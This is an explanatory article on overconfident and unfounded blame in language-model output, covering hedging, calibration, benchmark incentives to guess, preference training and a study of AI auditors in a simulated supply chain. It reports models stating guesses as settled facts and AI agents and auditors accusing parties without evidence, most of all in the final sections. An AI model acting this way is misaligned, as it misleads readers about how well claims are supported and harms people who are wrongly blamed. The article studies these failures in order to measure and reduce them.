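# Unsupported confidence and blame in AI-generated text: how to detect them and how to require that uncertainty be shown

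## What counts as unsupported confidence and unsupported blame

People use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions and to draft documents that others will act on, such as summaries, case notes and accident reports. The best-known fault in these texts is a false statement. Another is unsupported confidence, which means presenting something as settled when the evidence for it is thin or missing. Unsupported blame is unsupported confidence in a claim that someone or something caused a harm, broke a duty or acted with a culpable state of mind.

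Blame needs separate treatment because a wrong accusation can harm the person accused. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, mention legal assistance that misjudges who is responsible, health advice that blames the victim, and content moderation that treats victims as violators. Models make unfounded accusations. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), GPT-4.1 Mini named the first link in a chain of AI agents as the origin of an omission in 95% of cases, regardless of where the omission had entered.

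### Claims and how sure they sound

A claim is one statement that evidence can support or contradict by itself, and a sentence may contain several. *MetaFaith* (2025), a paper on how models express uncertainty, uses the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961." This sentence contains two claims, and "possibly" weakens only the one about the year. A single confidence grade for the whole sentence would be wrong about one of them.

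Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whatever the writer or model has to go on. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define it precisely enough to measure, under the name "decisiveness". It is the probability that a reader would give to the claim's being true, judging purely from the response:

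dec(A) = Pr[A is true | R, Q]

Here A is the claim, R is the response and Q is the question. The reader has to set aside anything they already know about the subject. Readers also differ, so the figure is always specific to a reader or group of readers.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, and a booster is one that strengthens it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses short lists of both, with hedges including "may", "might", "perhaps" and "seems", and boosters including "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly". It ignores a match when "not", "never" or a similar word appears in the three words before it, because "not clearly" is not a booster. Lists like these catch only the most obvious cases. The worked examples in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) include "sounds familiar" and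 "is what comes to mind", which weaken a claim without using any word from the usual lists. That paper also classifies "I know for a fact" as a hedge, so anyone comparing counts from different studies needs to check what each one means by the term.

A claim can sound sure without a booster, a word such as "clearly" or "undoubtedly". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives examples of sentences that five people rated for certainty from 0 to 100. "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year" got between 25 and 45, and a sentence that began "I'm positive that" got between 85 and 95. The flat statement "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina" got between 70 and 85. These are single sentences on unrelated subjects, so they suggest a ranking but don't show how much certainty each kind of wording adds. Jiang and Hyland (2025),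 in *Rhetorical distinctions*, found significantly fewer hedges and fewer boosters in ChatGPT's essays than in those of British university students. A search for boosters would therefore miss overconfidence in a text made up of flat assertions.

### Evidence, the model's confidence, and truth

The confidence of a claim is a fault only when it doesn't match the evidence in a source, the model's own confidence, or the truth. The word "overconfident" is used for all three mismatches. To distinguish them, suppose a press release gives a bridge's length as 412 metres, a typing error for 421, and omits the year it opened, which was 1998.

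A claim is supported if evidence in the source justifies stating it as strongly as the text does. Suppose a model's summary of a press release includes the sentence "The bridge is 412 metres long." The release contains enough evidence to support this claim, but the claim is false. The summary also includes "It opened in 1998," which is true but unsupported because the release gives no grounds for it. Catching both problems requires checking the summary against the release and against the facts.

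Suppose the model no longer has the release and someone asks it when the bridge opened. Its intrinsic confidence is an estimate of its own certainty, based for instance on how often it gives the same answer when the question is repeated. If it answers 1989 in nineteen tries out of twenty, "The bridge opened in 1989" matches its confidence but is false. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. If instead the twenty answers scatter over a dozen years and the user is told flatly that "The bridge opened in 1998", the sentence is true by luck but expresses far more certainty than the model's confidence supports.

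Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are correct. It describes many statements taken together. As Yona and colleagues point out, a model that attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration, yet its figures are no help in telling the right answers from the wrong ones. Faithful calibration is the match between expressed certainty and intrinsic confidence, and one can assess it for a single claim. (The same paper also uses "intrinsic" in another sense that is common in this field: an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, while an extrinsic one contradicts the world.)

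Neither kind of calibration measures whether a claim's confidence matches its source. For an incident report, that is usually what to check, because the logs are available while the true cause is often still unknown. A claim can also lose its support when a rewrite meant to preserve its meaning makes it sound more certain (certainty distortion).

### Four levels of blame

Blame claims differ in how much they allege. The table follows one constructed case, a flooded basement and a night porter, through four levels.

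| Level | Example | Evidence it needs that the level below does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | "The porter opened a valve in the basement at nine." | A record that ties the person to the event |
| Causal contribution | "Opening the valve flooded the basement." | Something that links the act to the harm and counts against other causes, such as a burst pipe |
| Breach of a duty | "The porter broke the rule to close the valve before leaving." | A rule or role that bound the porter, and evidence that the porter did not keep to it |
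| Culpable state of mind | "The porter knew the valve was open and could not be bothered." | Evidence of what the porter knew, intended or disregarded |

Psychologists have long treated these questions as separate. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes people as working through them in order. People first ask whether the event violated a norm and whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, they may feel anger or sadness but have no one to blame. If an agent did, they ask whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, the agent's reasons determine how much blame is due. If not, people ask whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether the agent could have.

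Yu and colleagues draw on this model and two older ones, and conclude that contributing to an outcome does not by itself make someone responsible for it, and that being responsible does not by itself make them blameworthy. In one of their test stories, a general orders an artillery strike through a platoon leader and a soldier. The general lets the platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings, and he picks the one where workers are cleaning. The platoon leader and the soldier know about the workers, but the general does not. All three are part of the causal chain, and a reader who saw only a record of the orders could not tell how their responsibility differs. The paper also separates intending an act from intending its result, since the porter can mean to open a valve without meaning to flood anything.

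Each level alleges more than the one below it, but establishing a higher level does not establish the lower ones. The textbook chapter *Negligence Torts*, for example, treats the duty of care, its breach and causing an injury as separate elements, each of which the claimant must prove. The porter might break the rule by leaving the valve open on a night when the water came in through the roof, in which case the breach would be real but would not have caused the flood.

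The scheme needs a separate label for missing information. Yu and colleagues had people annotate real-life stories for factors such as foreknowledge and obligation. They let annotators mark each factor as present, clearly absent, or impossible to determine from the story, and told them not to infer hidden motives. If a record has no information about what the porter knew, it does not show whether the porter knew. Some disagreement remains even when the story is complete. The study's two psychology experts chose different grades of responsibility or blame for about one question in eight.

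Anyone who blames someone has a duty to give grounds. Malle and colleagues observe that people accept "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why" but not "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why." Yona and colleagues (2026) propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations and treating properly hedged errors as hypotheses. That seems right for the opening date of a bridge but too lenient for accusations, which need grounds even when hedged. "The porter may have been drunk" sounds unsure, but if nothing in the record bears on drinking, the writer had no reason to raise it and has still put the idea in the reader's mind.

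### Blame without an accusing word

A text can place blame without using words like "fault" or "careless". "The porter did not close the valve" and "The porter failed to close the valve" report the same fact, but "failed to" adds that the porter was supposed to close it. A writer who uses it is claiming a breach of duty and needs to cite a rule or role that created the duty.

The *Safety investigation jargon buster* from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which examines risks to patients in England, warns against reports that dwell on what people "could or should have done". The jargon buster defines "human error" as a hindsight judgement that attributes blame to individuals. A study of clinical incident reports, *narrative perspective person references and evidentiality*, notes that even the form category "user error" already implies a responsible individual.

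Readers can blame a person more for an accident when the sentence describing it makes that person the doer. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. In one, Mrs. Smith "had ignited the napkin"; in the other, "the napkin had ignited". The events and the content words were the same. Students who read the first version rated her blame at 4.83 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.01 for the second. They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 compared with $689. In another study, about a costume that tore during the 2004 Super Bowl show, the wording shifted blame even among people who watched the video.

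*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two fire experiments. The results held in English. In Croatian, the effect on blame was smaller and the effect on the money did not appear, so the English figures are a poor guide to other languages.

Both papers compare "she ignited it" with "it ignited". Unlike either of these, the passive "it was ignited" implies a doer without naming one. Evidence on the passive is weaker. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee studied more than 22,000 forum posts in which people described a conflict and asked who was in the wrong. Posters' use of the passive about themselves varied with the verdict they received. But the posters had also done different things, so the pattern cannot show that grammar affected anyone's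 judgement.

Some institutions require investigators to use wording that assigns blame. The US Forest Service's accident guide told investigators to "Write causal factors in the active voice, clearly identifying the actor(s)" (quoted in Vesel, *The Power and Pitfalls of Language in Accident Investigation*). Vesel's thesis, *Language Bias in Accident Investigation*, concludes that the guide's language makes people look like the only causes. Under the guide's instruction, an investigator who has established only that someone was present must either leave that out or present that person as a cause.

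Removing all mention of people to avoid unsupported blame can understate the evidence, as when a log shows who made a change but the text says only "a change occurred." The software company Atlassian recommends "blameless" reviews of outages, in which teams assume good intentions and build a timeline before investigating the incident. But Atlassian accepts in *How to run a blameless postmortem* that such a review may identify who made a mistake.

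### A constructed outage report

Outage reports cover times, causes and people in a few lines, and the events behind them are ordinary. Atlassian describes an engineer's mistake in a configuration file that took down the whole company for 45 minutes. The report below and the record behind it are invented. Suppose a language model wrote the report for an online shop after half an hour of checkout problems. "Deploying" a configuration change means putting new settings into the running system, and "rolling back" means restoring the old ones.

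1. "An engineer deployed a configuration change at 14:02."
2. "Checkout errors rose from 0.2% to 11% at 14:09."
3. "The change caused the outage."
4. "The engineer carelessly skipped the required test."
5. "Rolling back at 14:31 fixed the problem."

The model had this record to work from:

- a deployment log, with the engineer's change at 14:02, and a rollback log, with its reversal at 14:31
- a graph of checkout errors, which climbs from 0.2% to 11% at 14:09 and recovers by 14:40
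- a chat message that reads "maybe the deploy?"
- an entry for a database failover, meaning a switch to a standby database, that finished at 14:36

The record contains nothing about tests: no rule that requires one, no result, and no note that anyone left one out.

### Requirements to indicate uncertainty

An uncertainty-indication requirement is a rule that a text must show which of its claims are uncertain. It can appear in a prompt, a developer's policy, a house style or a law. In 2024, Yona and colleagues tried a one-sentence version in a prompt, instructing a model that was unsure of its answer to "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer". In a longer text, the rule calls for a separate mark for each uncertain claim (a claim-level mark), such as "probably" or a remark that the point can't be determined from the logs.

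A label saying only that AI was used doesn't show how well the evidence supports each claim. The State of Oregon's *Responsible AI Usage Policy* (2026) suggests "AI-assisted draft. Reviewed by staff." for AI-generated content, which tells readers how the text was produced. For chatbots it suggests "AI can make mistakes. Check citations to verify." Placed above the outage report, this general notice would apply equally to all five sentences and wouldn't show which ones to doubt. Oregon's test for disclosure is whether a reasonable person would feel misled on learning later that AI was involved. The test for an uncertainty-indication requirement is whether the wording misleads a reader about how well the evidence supports a given claim, and text written without AI can also fail it.

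## Why models sound surer than the evidence allows

To build a chatbot, developers train a model to predict text (pretraining), train it further to follow instructions and give responses that people like (post-training), and run it inside a chat format. Along the way they compare versions by test scores. Each of these steps can add unsupported confidence, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

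### Pretraining: facts that leave no pattern

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text whose statements aren't labeled true or false. Models learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares learning them to working out a pet's birthday from its photo. A model can still learn where a date belongs in a text and what it should look like.

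In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their main theorem is that a model that fits its training text well will produce some errors even if that text contains none. The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements to be sorted come from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. A model that hardly ever wrote errors would therefore also sort well. Where nothing could sort well, because the facts have no pattern,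 the model must write errors. The bound is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the source of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the gap were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would make the model fit its text better.

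In ordinary text, "was born on" is nearly always followed by a date and hardly ever by a statement that the date is unknown. A model that reproduces those proportions has to produce birth dates even for people it has no information about, and almost every date it could produce is wrong.

For arbitrary facts like these, the paper derives a simpler estimate. The error rate should be at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This share serves as an estimate of how much the training text left out altogether, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Capital cities appear again and again, and models rarely get them wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the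 work, cites a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns that largely corroborates the relationship.

A finished product can avoid errors despite the theorem. A program that answered from a fixed list, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else would never make one, but it would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ. The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, and some errors have other causes. Kalai and colleagues point out that the titles of books and articles usually appear many times in training text, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. They suspect that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of publications.

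*Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala counts any statement that belongs to the distribution of documents as a fact. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real training text contains many mistakes that a model can copy, so models will probably make more errors than the bound requires.

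The bound's biggest gap in explaining unsupported confidence is that it measures false statements but not how confident they sound. An invented birthday in the usual format sounds as sure as a real one. But post-training could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know" or "I think", and the theorem can't explain why it often doesn't.

### Grading: why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention (declining to answer because the evidence is too weak). Under this rule, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Guessing still scores higher on average when the chance of being right is only one in 365.

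Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and taking off t/(1 − t) points for an error. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the 30% guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip. The 2026 version has 3.)

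| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Guess with a 30% chance | Guess with an 80% chance | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

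The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. On accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, but if each error subtracted one point, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5. When Kalai and colleagues added a note that only correct answers earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and came out slightly ahead of o4-mini on accuracy too.

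Benchmarks measure models but don't train them, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claim is that they contribute indirectly, because developers choose data, training methods and finished models by benchmark score and so end up favouring models that guess. That is plausible, but the arithmetic can't prove it because it depends on how companies make decisions.

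Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper tests part of this explanation. Four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) were given a simple fix for errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The fix reduced errors in all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy, in GPT-5's case from 49% to 42%. When each error lost a point, however, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the fix, though the experiment doesn't show how often developers have done so.

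Another way to test the account is to tell models the penalty for an error and see if they guess less. The results are mixed. In the same 2026 experiment, the models abstained more when the question stated a higher threshold, but still not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models barely changed how often they answered when the penalty for errors rose. They gave ten models questions from three benchmarks, with stated penalties of up to 100 points per error. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. The models still answered nearly every question, and adding an instruction to "use this confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain" changed very little.

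The researchers then applied the rule themselves, discarding any answer in which the model's stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this improved every model's score under high penalties. So the stated confidence contained useful information that had not affected the decision to answer. But none of the ten scores rose above zero, the score for never answering, so the stated confidence was also too high.

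Differences in prompt wording may explain some of the conflict. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a similar test in which a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B. Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to generate twenty paraphrases to find a prompt that worked. A prompt that works on one model may therefore fail on another, and a null result with a single prompt is weak evidence about a model.

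Changing the reward during training has a clearer effect. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that when training rewarded the model Qwen3-8B for admitting uncertainty, it went from rarely abstaining to abstaining on 55% of one set of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. This is the best support for the incentive account because it shows that rewarding abstention can control how much a model guesses.

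All of this concerns whether a model answers or abstains, not whether it hedges. Right-or-wrong scoring need not punish a hedge, since a grader that looks only for the right year could give "probably 1998" the same point as "1998". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") don't cover hedges. To explain why models leave out "probably", we have to look at how people rate their responses.

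### Preference training: raters mark down hedges

In preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges, the chatbot learns to avoid them, even if nobody intended that.

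*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. The study is still worth knowing in detail because it traces the problem from the models' wording to the raters and then to the readers.

The researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions to each model with 49 different prompts. When they asked only the question, no more than 5% of answers contained a hedge or booster. When they also asked the model to indicate its certainty, 65% contained one, but boosters outnumbered hedges. Overall, 20% of answers had a booster and 14% had a hedge.

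Answers with a booster were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 32% for answers with a hedge and 25% for random guessing. Boosters went with higher accuracy, but they expressed far more certainty than the results justified. The 53% figure comes from hard exam questions with four options, mostly with prompts that asked for a show of certainty, so it is not the accuracy of confident answers in everyday use.

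To find the source, Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained used more hedges than boosters, as did a GPT-3 model with instruction training but no RLHF. Models with RLHF used more boosters than hedges. The researchers also fed short openings such as "I think it's" to a publicly available reward model. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, openings with a booster 0.82, and openings with a hedge −1.86.

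In the human choices behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Boosters such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Raters therefore preferred plain statements, which readers take as confident anyway. The difference for hedges is statistically significant but only about half a percentage point. The comparison also doesn't separate right texts from wrong ones, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse answers.

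The study's reader experiments show that the missing hedges matter because participants took an answer without any marker to be as sure as one with a booster. Participants in the United States saw trivia questions about obscure capital cities, along with the start of an answer from an imaginary AI called Marvin. They could rely on Marvin or choose to look the answer up later. They relied on both plain statements and answers with boosters about 90% of the time, and looked up answers with hedges about 90% of the time.

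In three further versions, participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got no points for looking it up.

| Marvin's wording | Good decisions while the wording was misleading | Good decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Always matched correctness | – | 97% (all rounds) |
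| Five wrong answers with boosters in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |

Readers recovered from Marvin's early underconfidence but not from its early overconfidence, at least within the 30 rounds that followed. Each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers dropped the worst-performing fifth to exclude careless ones, so the exact figures could easily shift in a larger study. Still, the difference suggests that early overconfidence does more harm.

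Newer work supports the same conclusion about reward models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues in which reward models tended to favour confident responses whether or not they were correct. It also cites work by Xiao and colleagues on "preference collapse", in which training on preferences concentrates a model's probability on one answer and neglects alternatives that could be right. Preference collapse affects the model's intrinsic confidence as well as its wording, so adding hedges afterwards would not fully fix it.

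### What instruction tuning does to calibration

Instruction tuning is the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually comes with a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Earlier studies had found that tuned models are worse calibrated than their base versions, but had tested the tuned models only inside the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of tuning from that of the template.

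The study tested six open-weight models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It ran each one as a base model, a tuned model without the template and a tuned model with it. It took each model's confidence from the probabilities the model gave to options A to D.

The main measure was expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence, with larger groups counting for more. If the answers in one group have an average confidence of 95% and 80% of them are right, that group's gap is 15 points.

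Instruction tuning made the models 3.7 points more accurate on average but raised their calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 2.7 points. The increase varied a lot between models. Tuning alone raised the error from 5.7% to 8.0% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 6.2% to 38.4% in Gemma 3 4B. This suggests that the increase depends on how a developer does the tuning, but the study compares only the published base and tuned versions, so it can't show which part of the tuning is responsible.

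### Chat format: more confidence in "its own" answers

The chat format has a second effect, which appears when someone asks a model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer and asked how confident they were in the answer. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had just given it, or in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to "true" when judging the answer, a percentage, and a choice from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

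On MMLU, models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16, 18 and 27 points for the three methods. The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is an average over the six models for the method with the largest gap. Gaps for individual models ranged from 1.5 to 46 points. The pattern also held on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), though the average gaps on TruthfulQA were only 8 to 11 points. In a check on MMLU, GPT-5.2 had gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

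Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's, which the paper calls "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have the opposite effect. The researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, and asked how confident the model was in it, so the model had not necessarily chosen the answer itself. Only one option can be right, so the confidence in the four should add up to 100%, but it added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

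The prompts for the percentage method differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer, which weakens the comparison a little. One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so some of the gap could come from that word. This hardly matters in practice, because the remedy changes both the wording and the position.

The remedy is to put the question and the model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. This requires no retraining or access to the model's internals. On MMLU, it cut calibration error by an average of 10, 18 and 26 points for the three methods, and on GPT-5.2 by 8, 9 and 11 points.

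These gains need careful interpretation because three of the four options in each MMLU question are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option will improve the score. The researchers found no clear difference in how the framing shifted confidence in right and wrong answers. The remedy therefore reduces inflated confidence, but there is little evidence that it helps distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Even with the user's framing, confidence in the four options added up to between 135% and 243%.

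Someone checking the constructed outage report who asks the model in the same chat "How sure are you that the change caused the outage?" is therefore likely to get an inflated figure. It is better to paste the sentence and the logs into a new conversation and ask there. The studies so far cover only questions with a known answer, so nobody knows how large the difference would be for a disputed cause.

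### What experiments have shown and what is still conjecture

Controlled comparisons in several model families support both the effect of instruction tuning on calibration and the effect of framing an answer as the model's own. The pretraining bound is proven, given its assumptions. The claim that benchmarks influence what companies build is still only an argument. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described the 2025 paper of that name as "entirely theoretical". None of the studies above ran a direct test, which would train the same model twice, choosing among versions by accuracy in one case and by a score with penalties in the other.

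Models may have a separate problem with choosing words to express certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts and had them pick a phrase for each from a fixed list, such as "very likely" or "highly uncertain". The models mostly repeated their choices when given the same input, but the choices often didn't follow the order of the numbers, especially when describing a forecast's uncertainty. Supplying the exact figures didn't solve the problem. A model could therefore estimate its own certainty well and still express it badly. But the study's score measures whether stronger words go with higher numbers, so it doesn't show that models tend to sound too sure. Most of the nine models were small, though GPT-5.4 was among them.

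The least tested idea is that models copy the confident tone of certain genres. Science news often turns "was associated with" into "causes", and a model trained on a lot of it might do the same when summarising a study, which would be one explanation for certainty distortion. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues, in a 2024 study cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, suggested that when models give confidence figures, they may be imitating how people express certainty.

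Zhou and colleagues found that base models preferred hedges, which counts against a simple version of this idea, since base models learn almost entirely from existing text. The idea might still hold for particular genres. Their prompts were exam questions, and a base model might hedge on those but still write flat assertions under a news headline. One could test this by having base models continue the openings of news stories and of journal articles on the same findings, and comparing the certainty of each continuation with what people wrote.

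## Why models name a culprit without evidence

When a model blames one person or component rather than another, the choice often comes from its input. A question may presuppose that someone is at fault, or a report form may have a field for the cause. An earlier message may contain an accusation, or a log may show one event shortly before another. Training helps explain why the model sounds too sure, but not why it blames that particular target.

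The most detailed evidence comes from *Audit Without Verification*, a September 2026 study of how an AI auditor assigns blame when something goes wrong in a chain of AI agents. Agents here are language models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

### A supply chain with planted defects

The study simulated a supply chain with six steps: raw material certification, manufacturing, inspection, freight, distributor intake, and shop intake. One agent handled each step and filed a report. If an agent thought something was wrong, it reported the type of problem and the step where it suspected the problem began, and described the problem in its own words.

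In half of the cases, the researcher had planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. The other half were clean copies of the same cases. Agents saw the paperwork grow from step to step but never saw each other's reports. All the agents were GPT-4.1 Mini in one set of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other.

A different model, Qwen3-30B, acted as the auditor and had to name the step where the defect entered. It read either the agents' reports and the initial paperwork, or the full paperwork without the reports. Random guessing among the five possible steps would be correct 20% of the time.

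### Questions that presuppose a fault

In one test, the prompt stated that there might or might not be a defect and that reporting none was a correct answer. The auditor accused no one in the 7,996 clean cases where every agent had stayed silent. But it named a party in only about 40% of the cases that did have a defect, so the lack of false accusations doesn't show that it checks carefully.

An earlier run used a prompt whose second line said there was a defect, which was false for clean cases. With this prompt, the auditor agreed that there was a defect in 62.3% of the silent clean cases from GPT-4.1 Mini and 83.3% of those from Claude Haiku. The paper discloses this as a fault in the prompt and draws no conclusion from the result because it measures compliance rather than fabrication. That is fair, but people who ask a model "Who caused this?" build the same kind of assumption into their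 question. The percentages count only agreement that a defect existed, so they don't show how often the auditor would have gone on to name an innocent party.

A prompt that asserted a defect sometimes made the auditor less accurate even when there was one. On defective cases from GPT-4.1 Mini, the auditor found the right step 26.0% of the time with that prompt and 38.2% with the neutral one. On defective cases from Claude Haiku, the prompt made no difference.

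### Forms with a field for the cause

The agents could leave the "suspected origin" field blank, but only 0.2–0.3% of the reports that flagged a problem did so. GPT-4.1 Mini named step 1 as the origin in 95% of omission cases. This varied little with which document was missing. It named step 1 in 97% of cases when the document was a quality control sign-off and in 88% when it was a final release check.

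The paper measures how much these answers reveal about the true origin. Knowing the right step out of five gives about 2.3 bits of information. In omission cases, GPT-4.1 Mini's answers gave 0.046 bits and Claude Haiku's gave 0.715. A reader of a single report couldn't see this, because "Suspected origin: step 1" looks like the result of an investigation. The study didn't test the form without the field, so it can't show that the field caused the guessing. It does show that permission to leave a field blank is not enough to make models abstain.

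According to the paper, agents were worse at tracing defects to their own company because of where those defects entered the chain, not because the agents were protecting their own side. In some runs one company owned several steps. With three companies in the chain, GPT-4.1 Mini agents found the origin 44.3% of the time when the defect came from another company but only 13.4% when it came from their own. However, a defect from an agent's own company also tends to have entered close to that agent's step. When one company owned the whole chain and there was no side to protect, accuracy one step after the defect still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the defect was. At matching positions, the figures for one company and three companies were almost the same.

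Real report templates also include a field for the cause. *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety* (Le, Pieper and McGarvey, 2024) describes how Datadog, a monitoring software company, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to draft outage reports. The template had sections for "What Happened" and "Root Cause", but Le and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't derive causes because they received incident details and chat messages but no infrastructure data. A newer model with the same inputs would lack the same information.

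A field for a single cause may also have no single right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark the steps that made 289 runs go wrong, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, whether a step counts as a mistake depends on whether the analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first or could start by writing code.

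*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used replays to look for the action that decided each failure, but under its rule most failures had no such action. When the agent had failed to do something, the label defaulted to the point where the agent gave up. This convention is sensible for a dataset, but a reader who sees only the label could mistake that point for the cause.

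### Repeating an earlier accusation

The supply-chain auditor accused nobody when the agents raised no alarm, but it often repeated their false alarms. In cases with no defect where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party 34.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 Mini and 62.6% with Claude Haiku. The Claude Haiku figure comes from only 281 cases because that model raised few false alarms. In Claude Haiku cases with a real defect, the auditor named someone less often, 40.4% of the time.

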